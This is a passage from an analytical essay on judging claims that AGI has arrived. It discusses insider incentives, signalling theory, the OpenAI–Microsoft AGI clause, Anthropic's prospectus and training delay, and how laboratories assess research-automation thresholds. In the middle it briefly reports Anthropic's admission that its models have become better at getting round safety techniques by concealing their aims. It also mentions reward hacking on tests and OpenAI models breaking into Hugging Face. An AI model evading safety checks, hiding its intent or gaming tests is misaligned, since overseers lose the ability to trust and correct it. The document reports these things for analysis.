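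Data from other companies show what such counts can leave out. Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams' work, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. A developer in one of these teams could truthfully report finishing more work even if colleagues had to spend time fixing it.

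None of this measures the real gain inside AI laboratories, where staff use the newest models and know them better than anyone. METR would like to run its survey there, and suggests that companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over asking employees about themselves. For now, laboratories rely partly on small staff surveys, sometimes of fewer than 20 people, even in formal assessments of what their models can do.

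### Inside a laboratory

Working in a group at a laboratory adds to the errors that a person can make alone. People choose where to work, and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy will seldom apply to a company whose stated goal is to build it. Suppose that one programmer in ten expects AGI soon, and that these programmers are nine times as likely as others to apply. Half of the applicants will then be believers before they have seen the company's models. A high level of belief among staff is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems. It would be more informative to know how many changed their minds after using a new model, and in which direction.

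Staff also see an unrepresentative sample of what their models do, because people share successes more often than failures. If a model solves a hard problem on 5% of attempts and 50 employees each try it once, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them succeeds. That employee posts the result, while the forty-odd who failed post nothing. After a year, an honest employee can remember dozens of astonishing results without knowing how often the model fails.

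Employees talk to each other, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Thirty engineers who watched the same ten demonstrations provide little more evidence than one would, much like the laboratories that confirmed polywater. A company could measure how much independent agreement there is by having employees write down their assessments of a model before they discuss it.

Not all of these pressures make insiders more likely to believe that transformative AI has arrived. Employees who test models for a living see failures that the public never sees, and some become harder to impress than customers. Laboratories also tolerate disagreement on this question, such as that between Altman and Kazemi. Many staff own shares in their employer, but the effects of money are a separate problem.

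### Sceptics

Kunda's account also applies to people who deny that AI can do much. A professor who has argued for ten years that language models will never reason has a reputation to lose if they do, and can find respectable grounds for dismissing each new result, as Pauling did with quasicrystals.

Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a California school that certain pupils, actually picked at random, were likely to make unusual intellectual progress that year. Many of the other children gained IQ points too, and the more they gained, the less favourably their teachers rated them. Critics have long disputed the study's main finding, that the chosen pupils gained more. But someone who was sure a machine would fail may feel the same irritation when it succeeds.

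Believers most often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding a harder test each time AI passes the last one. Sceptics are sometimes right to do this. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, so it was sensible to conclude that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. A sceptic who drops a test should be able to explain how a system could pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure. If the only objection is that the system passed, the sceptic is making excuses. Believers also change their standards, as Brockman did when he called AGI a "spiritual concept" even though his company had defined it in its charter.

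Sceptics can also go wrong by relying on old evidence that suits their view. The developer who described holding back tasks from METR's first trial said models had already improved so much that anyone still citing its result three months later would be mistaken. A sceptic who, in late 2026, cites that trial's 19% slowdown but omits the follow-up is being as selective as an engineer who shows only the best demonstration.

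Sceptics can guard against all this by saying in advance what would show they were wrong. Gary Marcus did so at the end of 2024 by publishing a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

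## What does an insider gain or lose by making the claim?

Marcus or Brundage must pay when their bet is settled. Most insiders who say that AGI has arrived have bet nothing on it, and many own shares that gain value if people believe the claim. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker in that position.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement someone can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two want different things. To adapt one of their examples to AI, suppose a model's ability lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An insider knows the value and would like outsiders to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. Outsiders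 want to believe the truth, and they know about the insider's bias.

The insider can't credibly report an exact number, because outsiders would expect some exaggeration and discount it, and the insider would then exaggerate more. But a vaguer message can still be credible. If the ability is below 0.3, the insider says "low", and outsiders guess 0.15, the middle of that range. If it is above 0.3, the insider says "high", and outsiders guess 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. At exactly 0.3, the insider would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so the insider has no reason to lie whether the ability is above or below 0.3. The more the insider wants to inflate outsiders' belief, the less they can learn. If the insider wants to inflate it by 0.25 or more, outsiders learn nothing from any message and should ignore it.

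In this example "low" covers less than a third of the range and "high" covers the rest, so the message that goes against the insider's interest is more precise. Altman's denial in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI was a "low" message. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs" was a "high" message, which fits a much wider range of systems. Real listeners have a harder job than those in the model because they often don't know how large a speaker's bias is or even which way it points.

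A costly signal is a statement or act that would mean a large loss for someone who did not believe it. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of employers who can't tell able applicants from others. In a simple case, able workers are worth a wage of 2 and others a wage of 1, and a year of education costs able workers the equivalent of 0.5 in wages but costs the others 1, because they find it harder. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education, able workers give up 0.75 to gain 1. The others would give up 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. Employers can then identify the able workers by their diplomas, even if nobody learned anything.

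In Spence's example, if the education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. An insider's sacrifice is therefore good evidence of belief only if someone without the belief would have refused to make it.

### Who gains from which statement

Founders and staff with shares gain when investors think their company's AI is powerful or ahead of its rivals', whether or not AGI has arrived. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, when it and its existing shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. The company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion.

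Chip suppliers gain if customers believe that more computing power produces more intelligence. Huang made that case in his post crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more GPUs. His opposition to a slowdown also fits this interest. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that when Amodei asked the industry in September to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but Huang had already opposed the idea. Parekh, a technology commentator, agrees with Huang, so the view is not limited to people who sell chips.

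A company raising money usually benefits more from saying that AGI is coming soon than from saying it has arrived. Investors pay for future growth, and if AGI is already here, they may wonder why profits aren't larger. This may be one reason Altman, after saying that AGI had gone whooshing by, immediately proposed superintelligence as the next thing to define.

Researchers can gain status without gaining money. Anyone who worked on the first AGI will be remembered for it, which gives the people who built a model a reason to think theirs was the first. But outside critics gain attention too, as when *Nature* published both sides of the exchange, while an academic who says the evidence is unclear gets fewer invitations.

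Safety advocates attract more readers and donors if people believe dangerous AI is close. A false alarm damages their reputation, though usually years later. Amodei warns about AI while his company, Anthropic, sells it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that Anthropic's work on risks has led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. The charge of hype has some logic, since warning customers that a product could be catastrophic also implies that it is powerful.

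Insiders also have reasons to deny that AGI has arrived. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, Parekh reports. A company that calls its model AGI gives officials a reason to step in again. It may also frighten the public and trigger duties under its own safety policy. Liability is another reason. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, or whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. A company that had advertised its model as the equal of a professional would struggle to argue in court that customers should have checked all of the model's work.

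These burdens fall mainly on the laboratories. Huang gets much of the benefit of saying that AGI has arrived but faces hardly any of the regulation or liability, so his claim deserves less weight than the same one from Altman or Brockman.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft in which the term AGI had financial consequences. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording through each version in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

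In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter and was about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's published account of its structure left its board to decide whether AGI had been reached. The board could therefore have declared AGI and kept OpenAI's most valuable technology from its largest investor. But it had a good reason not to, because the declaration would have started a fight with the company that supplied OpenAI's computers.

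The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This test had little to do with intelligence. A system that could do everything a person can do would fail if competition drove prices down to cost, and a mediocre but addictive product might pass. In the same month as the report, Kazemi said that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but his opinion about o1 could not have triggered anything under this test.

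In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to the companies' announcement, OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue when the panel verified AGI.

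A declaration under these terms would have been fairly credible, because OpenAI would have been publicly embarrassed if the panel had disagreed. Altman made his "we built AGIs" remark while these terms applied, but OpenAI announced no declaration. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. If Altman had thought the panel would agree with him, he would have had a strong financial reason to ask it.

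OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. OpenAI thus got part of what a successful declaration would have brought, without having to prove its claim to a panel.

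| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What a declaration offered OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Freedom to withhold AGI from Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported | Nothing until a system could earn that much |
| October 2025 | A definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an expert panel | An end to Microsoft's exclusivity and to the revenue share |
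| April 2026 | No definition needed | Nobody | Nothing |

Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era more than four months after the clause had gone, so he can't have been trying to get OpenAI out of its contract. That is one less reason to distrust him. But he also risked less by saying it than he would have a year earlier, when Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know exactly what he meant.

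### What an insider can say to investors

US law treats false statements much more strictly in a prospectus than on a podcast. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. If it contains a false statement of fact that matters to investors, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they checked carefully. To sue over a podcast or a post on X, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

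In both settings, opinions are much safer to state than facts. Courts assume that investors don't rely on vague boasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. It is therefore fairly safe to say "AGI has arrived" almost anywhere, but not to give a specific number. When Huang edited his post about Astra, he changed the number of chips and kept the claim about AGI.

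Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The law makes false statements expensive, but nobody in government has confirmed that the contents are true.

Anthropic states in its S-1 filing that its models now write much of its code, that this share is rising, and that they "increasingly perform our research", including research on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes this passage and also reports Anthropic's admissions that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are trying to do, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

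The share of code written by AI was stated both in conversation and in a prospectus, so the two claims can be compared directly. When Amodei gave Benioff the 90% figure in October 2025, he could narrow the claim a moment later without penalty. A year later, the company's prospectus contained a similar figure, which LeMagIT reported in the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The prospectus figure deserves much more trust because lawyers had presumably asked how the company counted it.

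The filing's boldest passages are about the future. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants to move Claude towards millions of autonomous collaborators whose assignments last for weeks, and warns that human reviewers may not keep up with them. After a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On this reading, the company is working towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote a month later that AI could not yet build its own successors without human involvement, though it might be able to soon.

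Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing don't include a claim by Anthropic to have AGI. Such a claim from a company selling $81 billion of shares would have been hard to miss, so its absence is fairly good evidence that the filing doesn't make one. Anthropic may be being cautious, or it may not believe it has AGI.

Anthropic loses less by including the filing's warnings than it appears to. A company that has told investors about a risk is harder to sue if the risk materialises, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The sentence saying that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" therefore protects Anthropic as well as informing its investors. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays the danger down and mentions existential risk only briefly. That is compatible with the warning's legal purpose, because the people selling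 the shares would want it kept short even though lawyers would want it included.

The admission about safety research is probably stronger evidence than either the plans or the warnings. It concerns the present, it could worry customers, and Anthropic could be liable if it were false. But the word "increasingly" could mean almost any amount.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards laws he would like to see. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training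 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A delay looks like a costly signal because a company that loses six weeks can't get them back. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth over those six weeks, the delay cost about $800 million, though the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the company could easily afford the delay.

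Spence's test also requires a loss greater than a company without Amodei's worries would accept, and such a company might well have accepted this one. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. The laws he proposes would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic has already begun. The share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. A company that thought the dangers were exaggerated could have wanted all of these benefits.

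The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. His group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has some interest in finding the companies' own measures too weak, but his correction favours Anthropic.

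This estimate measures what the world gains from the delay, not the strength of the signal, which depends on what Anthropic gives up. A company could sacrifice a billion dollars without delaying anything and still prove that it was serious about something. The estimate does count against Amodei less directly, because someone who believed that the next few years were as dangerous as he says might be expected to choose a sacrifice that gave the world more time.

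Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't an independent check. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days left him nearly speechless.

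Outsiders can't yet be sure that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a pretence. Anthropic's shareholders could also sue over it, now that the company is listed. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and they could settle the matter by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with what happened afterwards.

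Anthropic could have made the more expensive choice of delaying its IPO, the sale of its shares to the public, which would have cost its founders and staff personally. In September the political scientist David Karpf pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Instead, the company listed first, and the training delay came eleven days later. In Anthropic's favour, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, and within five weeks the company had slowed down a little on its own.

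The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders think their next model will need better protection than the last one, but it is not evidence that they think AGI has arrived. Amodei did not say that it has.

### Who is free to contradict the company

If Brockman's claim were badly wrong, some of his colleagues would know. An outsider can treat their silence as support for the claim only if those colleagues are free to speak.

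In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

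Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is a much clearer costly signal than Anthropic's delay, because he expected to lose most of what he owned, and someone with no serious worries about OpenAI would have signed. But a costly signal shows only that a person means what they say. Kokotajlo was plainly sincere about how fast AI was moving, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before a record share sale, and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He warned about danger and, like most laboratory insiders who dissent publicly, did not accuse anyone of overstating what the models can do.

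The law encourages that pattern. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

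An engineer who thinks "Welcome to the AGI era" is nonsense gets little protection from SB 53, because an exaggerated launch slogan doesn't pose a catastrophic risk. Federal securities law offers more. It bars companies from stopping people who want to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and informants can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. But the engineer would need to show that the company had misled investors about a fact, which is hard when "AGI" has no agreed definition. The absence of public contradiction of Brockman by OpenAI employees is therefore weak evidence that they agree with him.

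### Interested speakers can be right

An interest gives people a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true, so it weakens the claim as evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite. The Wright brothers had flown, even though they also hoped to sell their machine to the French government. Huang would probably have praised Astra in much the same words if it had been somewhat better or worse, so a listener who discounts his post completely should keep the opinion they had before reading it. A sceptic who becomes more confident that AGI has not arrived because a chip seller said it had is also making a mistake.

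A claim that AGI has arrived is most persuasive when it comes from someone who stands to lose by making it. Microsoft was in that position between October 2025 and April 2026, when agreeing that OpenAI had built AGI would have meant losing its own exclusive rights. Its agreement would have been more persuasive than anything Altman, Brockman or Huang has said on the subject.

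## How do laboratories decide that a threshold has been crossed, and who checks them?

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their plan for an expert panel before it had judged anything, so no outside body has had to rule on whether a company has built AGI. But the leading laboratories regularly judge their own models on narrower questions. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require a response, such as tighter security or an outside review, once a model reaches them. Many of these thresholds concern a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons. The thresholds for AI research are the most relevant to claims that transformative AI has arrived, because a company whose models could replace its researchers would have something like AGI in at least one profession, and could use it to build the next model.

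Companies publish their decisions about thresholds in system cards, which are long documents released alongside a model, or in periodic risk reports. Anyone who hears an executive say that AGI has arrived can check what the company concluded in these documents.

### The thresholds for AI research

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's models can cross the threshold by substitution or acceleration. Substitution means they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration means "double the rate of progress" compared with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to its research. For acceleration to count, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a large part of the doubling and that progress will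 speed up further if the trend continues.

Anthropic points out that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, a ninefold gain overall. To double that rate, it would have to fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if AI lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that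 OpenAI never explains how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has levels for machine learning research. In the September 2025 version, a model reached one level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached another if it could do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at about the same cost.

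If AI made a laboratory's progress two and a half times as fast, the laboratory would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would be only halfway to the speed that OpenAI calls Critical. Whether it had crossed DeepMind's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means in DeepMind's wording. Outsiders therefore need to know how a threshold is worded before they can interpret it, just as they need to know how the term AGI is defined.

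Anthropic has also changed its wording as its models improved. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would have crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of one entry-level, remote-only researcher. Since February 2026, the policy has referred to whole teams of top researchers instead. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate protections were not ready. It now recommends the strictest protections for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

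### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic discussed in the system card whether the model had crossed the threshold for AI research.

Anthropic began with automated tests made up of small AI research jobs, with targets based on how long a skilled person would need to reach them. In one, Mythos Preview had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

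When models pass a test's highest target, the test is saturated and can no longer measure how capable they are. Tests like these can only show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. A model that can't do eight hours of a researcher's work can't replace a research department, but one that can may still be unable to choose a project or to notice, after a month, that the project has gone wrong. Anthropic also warned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

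The company then asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said yes, and four others thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, on average.

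Anthropic did not treat that figure as evidence of acceleration, because faster work on individual tasks need not speed up progress to the same degree. Its models' benchmark scores had been rising faster than before, but it attributed this to advances its researchers had made without much help from AI. It said it could not publish the details because they were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It reached this conclusion mainly because staff who had used the model extensively did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The card includes examples of the model's shortcomings. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit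 Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, hear about it afterwards. Their approval is required only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky.

### How the reasoning changed

Before November 2025, Anthropic could rule out this threshold with automated tests alone. That month, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores the company had set in advance as the limit for relying on those tests, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used its coding tool heavily. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The median respondent reported being twice as productive, and the mean was more than three times. One participant in a discussion started by wunan on the forum LessWrong did not believe these figures and cited METR's trial, in which programmers thought AI had made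 them faster when it had made them slower.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that most of its automated tests were saturated and that its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests they were not all measuring the same thing.

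Sixteen people are a small sample. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still have missed them all about one time in twenty. A larger survey would only have measured opinion more precisely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's size, its question framing and the lack of any check that respondents were well calibrated. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR added that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

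In April the survey was no longer unanimous, and Anthropic relied mainly on its general experience of working with the model. The later cards are similar. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its researchers, and in September it put Mythos 5.1 "well below" them. These judgements may well be right, and Anthropic's staff know the work better than any outsider. But outsiders can't examine an impression that staff formed over weeks of private use, whereas they could at least argue about a test score or a count of survey answers.

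Outside evaluators also ran out of tests that were hard enough. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 roughly its 38 hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended task.

### Close to the line

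By the summer, acceleration had become the harder question. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two.

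METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. Nothing in the public version was plainly false, but Anthropic chose the wording, and readers could not tell how close the result was to two.

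METR's own estimate, published in November after eleven weeks at Anthropic, was no more decisive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Substitution was a clearer case, because METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

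A few days later Anthropic released its next model, sold as Claude Fable 5.2 and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2. The company ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed the ruling and described the company's method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He conceded that this method produces good decisions most of the time.

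Ten days after that release, Anthropic's shares began trading. There is no evidence that the listing influenced the ruling, and it isn't clear which answer investors would have preferred. But outsiders can't rule out such influence, since the company wrote the threshold, collected most of the data, interpreted it and would have borne the burden of a positive finding. The staff who answer the surveys also have a stake in the result. They may overrate a model they are proud of, or hesitate to give an answer that would create work for their colleagues.

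A positive finding now commits Anthropic to less, however. Under the current policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on it. This requirement is much lighter than pausing, so the company has less reason than before to avoid a positive finding, but such a finding also gives the public less protection.

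### Why the companies work this way

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical for hacking, the company needed to "say much more" about how its threshold worked. Laboratories do sometimes report findings that go against their own interests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. A model that reaches that level must have adequate safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the company's framework and recommends what to do.

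The phrase "cannot rule out" lets a company act before it is sure that a threshold has been crossed. It also helps to explain how the same laboratory can be cautious about a hacking threshold and relaxed about announcing an AGI era, since the announcement doesn't trigger any action.

Judgement has an advantage over fixed tests. If Anthropic had relied on test scores alone, it might have declared in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 could do a researcher's job, when hardly anyone who used the model thought so. The company writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and that a policy built on arguments leaves room to adapt. This is a good argument for flexibility, but a company can also use that flexibility to explain away a result it doesn't like.

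Companies make the decision themselves because they have the model first, employ the people who know how to use it, and want to keep their training methods from competitors. Anthropic regards outside review as an experiment, since there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. It adds that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which is close to what its critics want. Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders little to hold the company to. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement and that its new section on governance is thin.

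### What outsiders can see of unreleased models

The main government institutes that test some models before release are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which concentrate on threats to national security. According to the critic of OpenAI's red line, both institutes tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and the American one also tested its knowledge of biology, but self-improvement was the only category in the system card without an outside evaluator. That category is the most relevant to claims that transformative AI has arrived.

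METR has filled part of this gap at Anthropic. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release (METR, 2026). But its assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. The same terms applied when METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

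An outside review of a risk report goes deeper into the company's reasoning, though the company has already chosen the subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not ask for redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company does use such a veto, readers don't learn about it. Anthropic's policy sets better terms for full outside reviews. Reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The trust can also demand a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August report and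 thought it should next time.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. Between August and October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement on what was withheld.

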